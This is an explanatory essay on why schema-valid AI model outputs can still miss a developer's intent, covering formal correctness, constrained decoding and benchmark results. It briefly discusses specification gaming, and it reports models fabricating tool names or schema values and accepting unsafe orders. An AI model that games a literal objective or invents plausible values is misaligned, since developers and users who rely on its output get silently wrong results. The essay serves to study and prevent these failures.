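# The gap between valid AI output and the developer's intent in software

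## What does it mean for software to be correct?

A growing number of programs use an AI model for some of their steps. For example, a help-desk program might ask a language model to label each incoming email "billing", "technical" or "other", and then file the email under that label. If the model labels an email about a broken login "billing", the program still accepts the reply because it has the right form, and files the email in the wrong place. The gap between valid AI output and the developer's intent is the difference between a reply that has the right form and one that does what the developer wanted. Intent means what the developer wants the step to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down.

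A program is correct only relative to a specification, which is any written statement of required behaviour. For example, a function that returns the smallest number in a list is right if the caller needed the minimum and wrong if the caller needed the maximum, and you can't tell from the code alone which one the caller needed. Specifications can be formal or informal, and many cover only part of what matters. Computer scientists worked out this idea of correctness decades before AI could write software, and much of the vocabulary for describing the gap between valid output and the developer's intent comes from them.

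Meyer and Weber (2025) rebuild the theory of programming on this relation in *Meanings as programs*, using elementary set theory. They treat programs and specifications as the same kind of mathematical object and define correctness with the subset operator. Roughly, a specification allows certain results for each input, and a correct program produces only allowed results. Many programs can therefore be correct for one specification, and a loose specification is easy to satisfy.

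### The Hoare triple

The standard notation for a formal specification is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P is true when a piece of program C starts, the postcondition Q will be true when C finishes. Hoare introduced the notation, with slightly different punctuation, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), and credited the underlying approach to Robert Floyd.

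Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use a small example, a function called findMax that returns the largest number in a non-empty list *a*:

- P: the list has at least one element, |a| > 0
- C: result := findMax(a)
- Q: result ∈ a, and result ≥ x for every x in a

For the list [3, 9, 4], the answer 9 meets both halves of Q. The answer 4 is in the list but smaller than 9, so it fails the second half. The answer 12 is at least as large as everything in the list but is not in the list, so it fails the first. If the list is empty, P is false, and the triple holds whatever findMax does.

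Suppose someone writes only the first half of the postcondition, result ∈ a. Every correct answer still passes, but so does 3, so a faulty findMax that returns the minimum would get through, as Prasetya and colleagues point out. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes an output that does not meet the intent, and an incomplete postcondition is probably the simplest way to get one.

A Hoare triple also does not guarantee that C finishes. Hoare's example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves, with no precondition, that if the program ends, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The theorem covers even y = 0, when the program subtracts zero forever. This is called partial correctness, which means that any answer the program gives is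 right, but it may never give one. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. For the division program, proving this takes the precondition y > 0 and an argument that r shrinks on every round. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1974) extended Hoare's method so that one proof could establish both correctness and termination. Other theorists learned to reason backwards from Q to the weakest precondition, the least demanding P that guarantees Q.

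### Writing parts of a specification into code

Programmers usually want at least some of a specification in a form the computer can use, and types are the most familiar such form. A type declares what kind of value a variable holds or a function returns, and in many languages a type checker rejects mismatched code before the program runs. If findMax has the type "takes a list of integers, returns an integer", it cannot return a word, but it can still return the minimum or always return zero. Some specialised languages have types rich enough to express the whole postcondition, but the programmer must then supply something close to a proof.

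An assertion is a true-or-false condition that the programmer places in the code and the computer evaluates when execution gets there. The condition can be any expression the language allows, so the full postcondition of findMax fits in two lines of Python:

```
def max_post(result, a):
    return result in a and all(result >= x for x in a)
```

Design by contract uses assertions to divide responsibility. A contract consists of the conditions a caller must meet before a call and the conditions the result must meet after it. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares it to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's obligation is usually a benefit to the other. In Eiffel, the programming language built around the method, a routine can state its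 precondition in a "require" clause and its postcondition in an "ensure" clause, and the programmer can choose whether they are checked at run time.

The contract also determines which side is at fault when something fails. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Meyer therefore concludes that a routine should not test its own precondition "just in case", though many programmers find this uncomfortable. Redundant checks add code, and more code means more places for things to go wrong. His advice makes sense when someone can repair whichever side breaks the contract.

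### Testing, run-time checks and proof

Testing examines some inputs, a run-time check examines each execution as it happens, and a proof covers every input that the precondition allows.

To test a program, a developer runs it on chosen inputs and judges the results. Whatever does the judging is called the test oracle. It can be a table of expected answers, a postcondition like the one above, or a person. Some programs have no practical oracle, which is known as the oracle problem. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) illustrated how little testing covers with a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but no one could know in advance which, so all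 of them had to be right. He concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...".

That claim is a little too strong, because testing every input does prove a function correct when the set of inputs is finite, as Hillel Wayne observes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. The multiplier's inputs are also finite, but there are too many to test. Dijkstra also worried about large programs. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. For 100 components at 99% each, that is about 37%.

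A run-time check works on the live input instead of a chosen test input. Calling max_post after every call to findMax adds some extra passes over the list, and it would catch the minimum bug on the first list whose elements are not all equal. But the check can run only after findMax has produced a result, so the program must also handle failures of the check. Passing the check also covers only that one result.

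Proving a program correct requires being able to read it. Hoare opens his paper with the claim that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. One proof can therefore cover infinitely many inputs. The proof requires a formal specification and assumes, as Hoare acknowledged, that the programming language and hardware behave as the axioms describe. Developers rarely write formal specifications, and Prasetya and colleagues suspect the main reason is that companies think the work takes too much effort to require or encourage it.

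### Verification and validation

A program can pass every test, check and proof and still be the wrong program, because all of these compare it with a specification and the specification may be wrong. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which is checking whether the software meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification was what people wanted. The standard from the engineering body IEEE (2004) links verification to conformity with requirements, and validation to intended use and user needs. NASA's software engineering handbook describes validation as making sure that the right behaviours have been defined.

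Suppose a developer proves findMax correct and uses it to display the current temperature from a list of the day's readings. The display is right all morning as the air warms up, but it is wrong by evening because the developer wanted the latest reading and specified the highest. More verification would not help, because the code already meets its specification. Tests that the developer ran before noon would also have passed.

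Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is "whether it accomplishes the intentions of ...". His method applies if those intentions can be written as rigorous assertions about the values of variables. "The largest number in the list" can be written this way, but it is much less clear how to write an assertion for "the label that fits what this customer needs". Developers now give a lot of this second kind of work to AI models.

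### What happens in a call to a model

An AI component is a part of a program whose result comes from a trained model rather than hand-written rules. The model usually runs on a provider's computers, and ordinary code sends it requests and receives replies through an interface called the API boundary. The call site is the place in the code where the program builds the request, calls the model and acts on the reply.

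Google's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who use Gemini models, shows a typical request. It contains a model name, a prompt to extract the recipe from a paragraph about chocolate chip cookies, and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that a reply must have. This schema requires a recipe name, a list of ingredients (each with a name and a quantity) and a list of instructions. The preparation time, in whole minutes, is optional. The reply arrives as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the program converts it into variables. A reply that parses and matches the schema is a valid output, even if the values in it are wrong.

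The reply in Google's example is good. The paragraph gives a baking time of 9 to 11 minutes but no preparation time, and the reply omits that optional field. If the model had entered 10 there, or changed a teaspoon of salt to a cup, the reply would still have matched the schema but contained a semantic error, meaning that the output is valid but its content is wrong for the task. Google tells developers that structured output guarantees correct JSON syntax but not semantically correct values.

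A language model generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. One way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that would break the schema before picking from the rest.

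A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. Low values concentrate the probability on the top-ranked tokens, and at zero the software should in theory always take the top one, giving the same reply to the same request. However, Anthropic warned in 2025 documentation for its Claude models that results would not be fully deterministic even at zero. Some newer models don't let callers lower the temperature. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets it to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026.

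### Why a caller can rely on findMax and not on a model

Randomness is the most visible difference between a model call and an ordinary function call, but probably not the most important, because a perfectly repeatable model could still return the same wrong label every time.

Because the code of findMax determines what the function does, someone can prove the triple from that code once. Hoare noted that the proof then serves as a lemma for every program that calls the function. Whoever writes the calling code can reason from the postcondition alone, without knowing how findMax works. If the next step of the program needs a number that occurs in the list, Q guarantees that findMax returns one, so the two proofs can be combined. Replacing findMax with a faster version is also safe if the new version satisfies the same conditions.

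This chain of reasoning needs a proven postcondition to start from, and a model call has none. The code at the call site shows what the program sends and how it reads the reply, but the reply's content depends on an enormous number of weights set by training, and nobody knows how to derive from them a postcondition like "the label fits what the customer needs". Changing to a newer model is also risky, because there is no proven condition for the replacement to satisfy. Blame works differently than it does under a contract, too. A developer who finds that findMax breaks its postcondition can fix the routine, but one who gets a wrong label can usually only change the request, choose another model or handle the error in the surrounding code.

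A model is also a program, and its arithmetic is as definite as that of Dijkstra's multiplier, so a sufficiently patient person with the weights could deduce some things about it. But most callers do not have the weights. To them the model is a black box, and Dijkstra argued that one can only test a black box by sampling. Even with the weights, a caller often has no formal Q to prove, because no one has written one.

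The caller does have the schema. If a complete reply comes back and the provider enforces the schema properly, the program can count on the required fields being present with the right types. This is a postcondition, and it prevents many crashes. But it is incomplete, just as result ∈ a is an incomplete postcondition for findMax. The help-desk program is guaranteed one of its three labels, but the model can still label an email about a broken login "billing".

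## How can a valid output fail the developer's goal?

When the help-desk model labels a login problem "billing", the reply is fine by one standard and wrong by another. Writing the standards as sets makes it easier to work out what has gone wrong. For an input x:

- V is the set of outputs that the interface accepts, meaning those that parse and match the schema.
- Q(x) is the set of outputs that satisfy the written contract for x.
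- I(x) is the set of outputs that serve the developer's intent for x.

In the help-desk program, V is {"billing", "technical", "other"} for every email. Suppose the developer wants login problems classified as "technical" and has written this down. Then for an email about a broken login, Q(x) and I(x) both contain only "technical". The reply "billing" is in V but not in Q(x) or I(x).

V is the same for every x, because a program normally sends the same schema with every request. The contract usually includes the schema, so Q(x) lies inside V. Verification means checking that the output is in Q(x), and validation means checking that Q(x) agrees with I(x).

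I(x) is the least definite of the sets. Kang and Shaw (2024) point out in *tl;dr* that people often struggle to explain what they want from software before they have used it. A developer who has never thought about emails with two problems may not have decided how to label one. The sets are most useful for inputs where the developer would immediately recognise a wrong answer, which is probably most inputs.

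### How the sets come apart

An output can be in V but not in Q(x) when the developer has stated a rule that the program does not check. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that the postcondition of a model call "holds only where the program checks it". They examined 496 call sites in 40 open-source agents, which are programs that let a model choose some of their actions. One agent, TradingAgents, asks a model to pick at most eight market indicators and to use their exact names. Its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call (a request to run one of the program's functions), so a reply with eleven indicators passes, even though code can easily count them.

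An output can be in Q(x) but not in I(x) when the contract is wrong or incomplete. This problem is much older than language models. Kang and Shaw describe the 1993 accident in which Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran a runway, killing two people and injuring 56. The software used wheel speed to judge whether the plane was on the ground and could use reverse thrust. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway, so their speed was no longer a reliable sign that the plane had landed. Kang and Shaw also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems.

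The help-desk program can fail in the same way. Suppose the developer writes the rule "emails that mention a payment are billing", and a customer writes "I paid for a year yesterday and now I can't log in". Labeling the email "billing" follows the rule but sends it to the wrong team. Enforcing the rule more strictly would make things worse, because the check would reject "technical", the label the developer would have wanted.

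Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. They compare it to King Midas, whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold also turned his food to gold. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a guide from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes the task a designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. These correspond fairly closely to I(x), Q(x) and the output. But both works are mainly about training, which searches for whatever scores well and so tends to find cases where Q and I differ, whereas a single model call can produce such a case by accident.

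A contract can also reject a good output, one that is in I(x) but not in Q(x). In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) scored models on restaurant orders against an exact expected answer. A reply that omits a default size counts as a failure, though not an unsafe one, even if the kitchen's software would fill in the default and the customer would get the right meal. In a benchmark this only lowers a score, but in a live program the same check would reject a good order. When Weng and colleagues worked out what each call site should check, they included a constraint only if it rejected no legitimate variation in the output.

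Sometimes the schema rules out every good answer. If the program with Google's recipe schema receives a football report, no recipe name is right, but the schema requires one. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs says that the model will always try to follow the schema, and may hallucinate values if the input is unrelated to the schema. Unless the developer has provided a way to signal "no recipe", I(x) and V have no output in common, and any complete reply that constrained decoding produces is wrong. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence in such cases. The calling code then has to recognise that signal.

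The same sets apply when the output is a program. V is then roughly the code that compiles, Q(x) is the code that passes the tests and meets any other written requirements, and I(x) is the code that does what the developer wanted. Kang and Shaw expect that developers will have to validate generated code against an intent that is rarely formally specified.

### An order for two vegan bowls

Li's benchmark, OrderBench, includes the order "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado". Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, replied with a single item. In simplified form:

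```
{"status": "accepted",
 "items": [{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 2, "add": ["avocado"]}]}
```

The expected answer splits the order:

```
{"status": "accepted",
 "items": [{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": ["avocado"]},
           {"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": []}]}
```

The table checks the model's reply against six questions and, for comparison, gives an example that would fail each one. The pineapple and satay failures come from Li's tests.

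| Question | The avocado reply | What would fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Does it parse? | Yes | A reply that hits the length limit and stops halfway |
| Does it match the schema? | Yes | A quantity of "two" instead of 2 |
| Does it name real menu items? | Yes | A burger with pineapple, which the restaurant does not offer |
| Does it respect stated constraints? | Yes | Satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy |
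| Is it faithful to the request? | No | Two avocado bowls for a customer who wanted one |
| Does it lead to the right action? | No | A correct reply with two items, if the program reads only one of them |

Each question takes more information to answer than the last. The program needs only the reply and the schema to check whether the reply parses and has the right form. To check the items, it also needs the menu. To check for allergens, it needs to know what the customer is allergic to, and it may be relying on the model for that too, since the customer mentioned the allergy in plain English. Whether the reply is faithful depends on what the customer's sentence means. The right action depends on everything the program does afterwards. Occasionally a wrong reply still leads to the right meal, for example if the kitchen ticket also prints the customer's own words and the cook reads them.

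No fixed schema could have prevented this mistake, because the same reply would be right for a different order, "Two vegan bowls, both with avocado". The restaurant uses the same schema for both customers, so the schema has to allow some way of ordering two avocado bowls. More generally, V must overlap I(x′) for every order x′ that the restaurant wants to serve, so V will contain outputs that are wrong for x.

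Whether the reply is in Q(x) depends on what the developer wrote. Li's expected answer specifies the split, so by that standard the reply is valid but breaks the contract. A real restaurant's contract might require only that every item is on the menu and safe for the customer. The avocado reply would satisfy that contract, and the fault would be that the contract omits faithfulness.

### Three causes of the same failure

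A customer who receives two avocado bowls can't tell why. The model may have erred, as Qwen3 did. The specification may have been incomplete. If the schema has a single list of extras for the whole order, even a perfect model can't specify avocado on only one bowl. Or the model may have returned the correct two items and the calling code corrupted them, perhaps by merging items with the same name, adding up their quantities and keeping only the first item's extras.

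A developer who has saved the raw reply can usually tell these causes apart. If the saved reply is correct, the fault is in the calling code. If it is wrong, the model erred if the prompt, the schema and any other written rules determined the correct reply; otherwise, the specification was incomplete. Li recommends logging each model output with the checker's decision so that developers can rerun old cases after a change.

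The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A developer can permanently fix a bug in the calling code and can add a missing rule to the specification, but no repair guarantees that a model error won't come back.

Weng and colleagues found real examples in JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, and skyvern, which operates a web browser. JARVIS asks a model to choose from a pool of candidate tools. When the pool was empty, the model named a tool anyway in all five runs, inventing identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue. In skyvern, a policy engine denied a risky click in every run, but the code that carries out the clicks never read the decision. A better model might have prevented the failure in JARVIS, but not the one in skyvern. A failure can also have more than one cause, as in JARVIS, which could have caught the model's error by checking the tool's name against the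 pool.

### Why nothing raises an alarm

A model's reply can be complete and well-formed but have the wrong content, which the usual error checks do not detect. A program can respond to a failure only if code detects and reports it, often by raising an exception, which stops the program unless other code handles it. The checks around a model call can include ones for a lost connection, a reply that does not parse and a missing field. OpenAI's API also flags refusals, replies that reach the length limit and replies that a content filter interrupts.

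Automatic retries usually depend on the same kinds of signal. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine models with a program that validates each reply and has a retry loop. Under its schema, a reply lists the entities in a question and gives each one a type, such as "person", "place" or "organization". A reply that classed Manchester United as a person would satisfy the type rule, so that rule would not trigger a retry.

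Monitoring tools also miss valid outputs that fail the developer's goal. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a case in which a proxy, a server that relays messages between the program and the model, drops a crucial user message. Without that message, the model returns a hallucinated answer in well-formed JSON, and the web layer reports 100% success.

Often no person reads the output either. Weng and colleagues found that 71% of the outputs they traced went only to the program or to other models. An error is then discovered only if somebody notices its consequences. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from recurring. A person reading the system's output was the best way to detect incidents. This is only one system,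 but the result is not surprising, because developers write most tests for failures they have already thought of.

### Is this only input validation?

A sceptic might argue that developers just need ordinary input validation, because programs have always received well-formed nonsense from outside. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, already distinguishes syntactic validation, which checks the format, from semantic validation, which checks that the content is within expected bounds. MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds consistency between fields and conformance to business rules. It gives the example of "boat", which consists of valid letters but is not valid where a program expects a colour. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a security guideline, advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate its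 responses.

Checks on menu items, quantities and allergens are input validation, and a developer who has validated web forms will know how to write them.

Silent failure isn't new either, and ordinary software can produce it without a model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent API failure as a response that looks successful but does not answer the request. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent a commercial search API several versions of one query. With the number of employees written as "51,200", the vendor's format for a range, they got 28,417 results. With "51-200" they got 160,884, the same number as with no range, so the server had apparently ignored the filter. Both calls returned status 200, the web's code for success, with no error field.

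Kang and Shaw make a broader version of the sceptic's case. Ordinary components are often opaque in practice, cloud services change without notice, and many systems have no precise specification. They conclude that software engineers should adapt their existing methods and aim for fitness for purpose instead of strict correctness.

Input validation does not compare a value with the request. If a customer ticks "avocado" for both bowls on a web form, the form entry is the order. The program checks that the kitchen can make it, and a wrongly ticked box is the customer's mistake. A model's reply is instead an interpretation of an order the customer gave separately, in their own words, so it can be acceptable in every other respect and still misstate what the customer asked for. In MITRE's example, "red" passes the colour check even if the customer wanted blue.

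The postcondition of findMax also compares an output with its input, but nobody has a formula that can do this for "only one with avocado" and all the other ways people phrase an order. A developer who had such a formula would not have needed the model. A second model can make the comparison, but its verdict may also be wrong. OWASP similarly separates improper handling of outputs from overreliance, which concerns whether the outputs are accurate and appropriate.

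### When the developer and the user want different things

I(x) describes what the developer wants, which may differ from what the user wants. In the avocado order the two agree, because the restaurant wants customers to get what they asked for. They differ in another OrderBench order, "Classic burger with pineapple". The customer wants pineapple, but the restaurant doesn't offer it on burgers, so the expected response is to ask for clarification. Qwen3 accepted the order. A check that only compared its reply with the request would have passed it, even though the reply was wrong for the developer.

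The order "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries" is more awkward because the customer's requests conflict. Under OrderBench, the program should reject this order for safety. A customer who had forgotten that the sauce contains dairy would be grateful, but one who only wanted no cheese on the burger might be annoyed.

The developer's intent can also be bad. Kang and Shaw give the example of a model that faithfully reproduces discriminatory human decisions. If the developer asked for exactly that, the model's outputs are in I(x), but the people they affect still have good reason to object.

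## What does a schema guarantee, and how often are schema-valid outputs wrong?

The schema is the part of a contract that software can enforce while the model generates its output. Without enforcement, a developer asks for JSON in the prompt, tries to parse the response, and retries if parsing fails. Providers now offer constrained decoding, which, according to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, removes the need for retries over schema violations. Enforcing a schema doesn't guarantee that the contents are right, and it can even change which answer the model gives.

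### How constrained decoding works

JSON Schema (2025), the project behind the usual schema language, published an account of the method by .txt, a company that sells it. Suppose the help-desk model has written `{"label": "` and each of the three labels is a single token. The software then works roughly like this:

1. Before generation starts, it compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply. Here the grammar allows only "billing", "technical" or "other" after the opening quotation mark.
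2. The model computes its probabilities for the next token. Say it gives 0.50 to "login", 0.30 to "technical", 0.15 to "billing" and 0.05 to "other".
3. The software masks every token that cannot lead to a valid reply, which means setting its probability to zero. This removes "login".
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.50, so that they add up to 1 again. "Technical" rises to 0.60, "billing" to 0.30 and "other" to 0.10.
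5. It samples one token from the rescaled probabilities, adds it to the reply and goes back to step 2.

The masking step is complicated because the model's tokens don't match the grammar's units, which are whole strings, braces and commas. A token may be half a word, or a quotation mark and a brace together. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this token misalignment and describes it as the main source of complexity in constrained decoding software. At every step, the software has to work out, for each token in the vocabulary, whether any valid reply could still follow.

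If the software applies the mask exactly, every finished reply matches the grammar, whereas asking for JSON in the prompt only makes invalid replies less likely. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't cover what the output means or whether generation ever ends. The guarantee is a kind of partial correctness, like that of Hoare's division program.

### When the guarantee does not hold

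A reply that reaches the length limit can stop in the middle of a string. The mask does not prevent this, because it only ensures the reply so far could still become valid. A model can also refuse a request for safety reasons, and according to OpenAI's guide, the refusal may not match the schema. The API flags both cases.

Unsupported schema features are easier to miss. JSON Schema can require every item in a list to be different, or make a field required only when another field has a certain value. These rules are simple to check on a finished reply but much harder to enforce during generation, because what the model may write next depends on everything it has already written. In December 2025, .txt wrote in its JSON Schema article that nobody supported these rules during generation, although it was working on them.

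Claude's structured outputs also don't support some simpler rules, including limits on numbers and string length, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. A restaurant's schema might cap quantities at 20, but constrained decoding would not stop Claude from ordering 500 bowls.

Tools handle unsupported constraints differently. Anthropic's Python helper transforms the developer's schema before sending it and validates the reply afterwards, while the Java helper rejects constraints that the API doesn't support. When a schema is derived from a class, the Java helper also marks every field as required, even those the developer annotated as optional. If Google's recipe schema were treated this way, the model couldn't leave out the preparation time when the source doesn't give one.

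Geng and colleagues built JSONSchemaBench (2025), a set of about 10,000 real schemas, and used it to test six constrained decoding frameworks. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) reports that support for advanced features differed substantially between the frameworks. A developer therefore needs to know which schema rules a provider enforces, not just that it accepts a schema. For example, OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but does not enforce a schema.

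### How masking can distort the model's choice

Rescaling the probabilities can greatly change which reply comes out. Suppose the help-desk program allows only the labels "account closure" and "technical", and a customer writes that they can't log in. The model's most likely label is "account access", which is not on the list. For the first token, the model gives "account" a probability of 0.9 and "technical" 0.1. After "account", it gives "access" 0.99 and "closure" 0.01.

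The mask allows "account" because "account closure" is a valid label, so the software picks "account" 90% of the time. The mask then blocks "access", which leaves only "closure", so the software files 90% of these emails under account closure.

Now suppose the software let the model write freely and threw away every invalid reply. The model would write "account closure" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "technical" with probability 0.1. Among the valid replies, the share of "account closure" would be

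0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 8%

The other 92% would be "technical". Both methods return only valid labels, but masking has turned an 8% choice into a 90% choice.

Throwing away invalid replies is called rejection sampling. It exactly preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid replies, but it can be slow. In this example it would take about nine attempts on average, and with a strict grammar and long replies it could take too many to be practical.

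Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the general formula. Let c(w) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the partial reply w, would end up with a valid reply. To match rejection sampling, the software should choose each next token t with probability proportional to

P(t | w) × c(wt)

where wt is the partial reply with t added. Masking replaces c with 1 if any valid completion exists and with 0 if none does. In the help-desk example, c is 0.01 after "account" and 1 after "technical", but masking treats both as 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the general point that masked sampling can differ from conditioning the model on validity.

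Park and colleagues also produced the effect with a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, and the share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and once it had started with 0, the grammar forced it to write 00000, which it would almost never have written without the grammar.

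Computing c exactly is intractable because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Park and colleagues estimate it by sampling repeatedly, lowering the estimate for a partial reply each time they find more of its probability leading to invalid replies. The estimates converge on the right answer, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that they can take thousands of samples to start converging, and proposes a different sampling method. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) returns to rejection sampling, which is exact, but records invalid beginnings to avoid trying them again. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a lightweight correction to masking, and *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on, rewarding it for good complete replies.

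Developers who call a commercial API usually cannot choose between these methods, but they control the prompt. The distortion is small when the model would rarely break the schema even without the constraint, because c is then close to 1 for every token it is likely to generate. A prompt that listed the two permitted labels would probably have led the model to favour "technical" from the start.

### Do format rules make models reason worse?

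In 2024, researchers at the company Appier reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats like JSON. In one task, the models had to join the last letters of four names. The published chart showed Llama-3-8B-Instruct getting about 70% right in ordinary language and under 10% in JSON.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt traced much of this drop to the prompts. The JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or describe the schema. When Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the expected structure, the same model scored 77% with enforcement and 73% without. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were 78% and 77%.

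Kurt works for .txt, which has an interest in the result. The letter task has only 150 test questions, so a four-point difference is six questions. The rerun is good evidence that bad prompts caused most of the original drop, but weak evidence that enforcement improves reasoning. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) calls Kurt's rebuttal very compelling, but still finds that structured outputs can hurt performance.

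The method researchers use to extract answers from free text also affects measured accuracy. When Kurt scored one set of answers recorded by the Appier team, 35% counted as correct using a strict text pattern, 57% using a second model, and 61% using a few looser patterns. Differences this large could easily hide a real effect of output format or create an apparent one.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They compared free-form answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with a mask that enforced it, using reasoning tasks that covered maths, science and logic puzzles. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Adding the mask raised the share of replies in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%,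 but lowered the share of correct answers from 57.3% to 55.7%.

This suggests that the distortion from masking is usually small when the prompt already describes the format. The one large exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, which did well in JSON but scored only 29.5% on competition maths with an XML grammar enforced. Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. The newer model filled the answer field with text like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," so a developer who switched models could have received valid XML with no answer in it. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had optimised the newer model's training for JSON.

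Asking for a format may reduce accuracy because a model writes from left to right and may commit to an answer before it has finished working it out. A schema that puts the answer field before the explanation field presumably makes this worse. In the open models, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-form ones, and answers changed from right to wrong most often when the length changed a lot. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Hidden reasoning before the reply improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

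*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion. It attributes the harm to making models produce schema-compliant tokens before they have finished reasoning, and finds that models with spare capacity don't lose accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher on average with a format than without one. Format rules can also help where a malformed answer would be useless. According to Tenckhoff and colleagues, JSONSchemaBench found that constrained decoding can improve accuracy on downstream tasks.

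Format rules can damage reasoning, but the damage seems mostly avoidable for recent models. It is also too small to explain most of the wrong values in the benchmarks below, where models often make nearly as many mistakes, or more, when the format isn't enforced.

### OrderBench: valid restaurant orders

Li's OrderBench, the source of the avocado order, contains 300 restaurant orders in ten categories, including negated extras ("no onion"), allergies and unavailable items. Four open models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also enforcing it. In each cell below, the prompt-only figure comes first and the figure with enforcement second.

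| Model | Schema-valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0.0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

An unsafe acceptance is an order the model accepted but the restaurant should not fill, for example because of an allergy. Enforcement corrected the format of Llama's and Gemma's outputs and modestly reduced their unsafe acceptances. It significantly changed semantic success only for Gemma, which still failed 98% of the time.

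Semantic success is a strict measure, though, and probably makes GPT-OSS look worse than it was. With enforcement, GPT-OSS failed on 56 of the 300 orders. It did worst on dietary conflicts, such as a vegan asking for extra cheese, failing on 19 of 30. But it gave the wrong status (accept, reject or ask for clarification) on only about four orders in the whole test. So in at least 15 of those 19 failures, it correctly did not accept the order, but it listed items that should not have been there or recorded the customer's constraints inexactly. A program that ignores the item list of an unaccepted order might still have behaved correctly.

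Other mistakes would reach the kitchen. GPT-OSS failed on 30% of orders in which an extra applied to only some of the items, as in the avocado order. With enforcement, it failed on 37% of orders with negated extras. Li generated the orders from templates, using a seven-item menu and a single prompt, and warns against reading the rates as estimates for any real restaurant. Still, semantic success ranged from 2% to 81% even when every output was schema-valid.

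### The Structured Output Benchmark: extracting facts from documents

Many programs use models to copy facts from a document into a database. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on this task in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave the models Wikipedia passages and text transcripts of scanned documents and recorded meetings. The newest models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3.5-35B.

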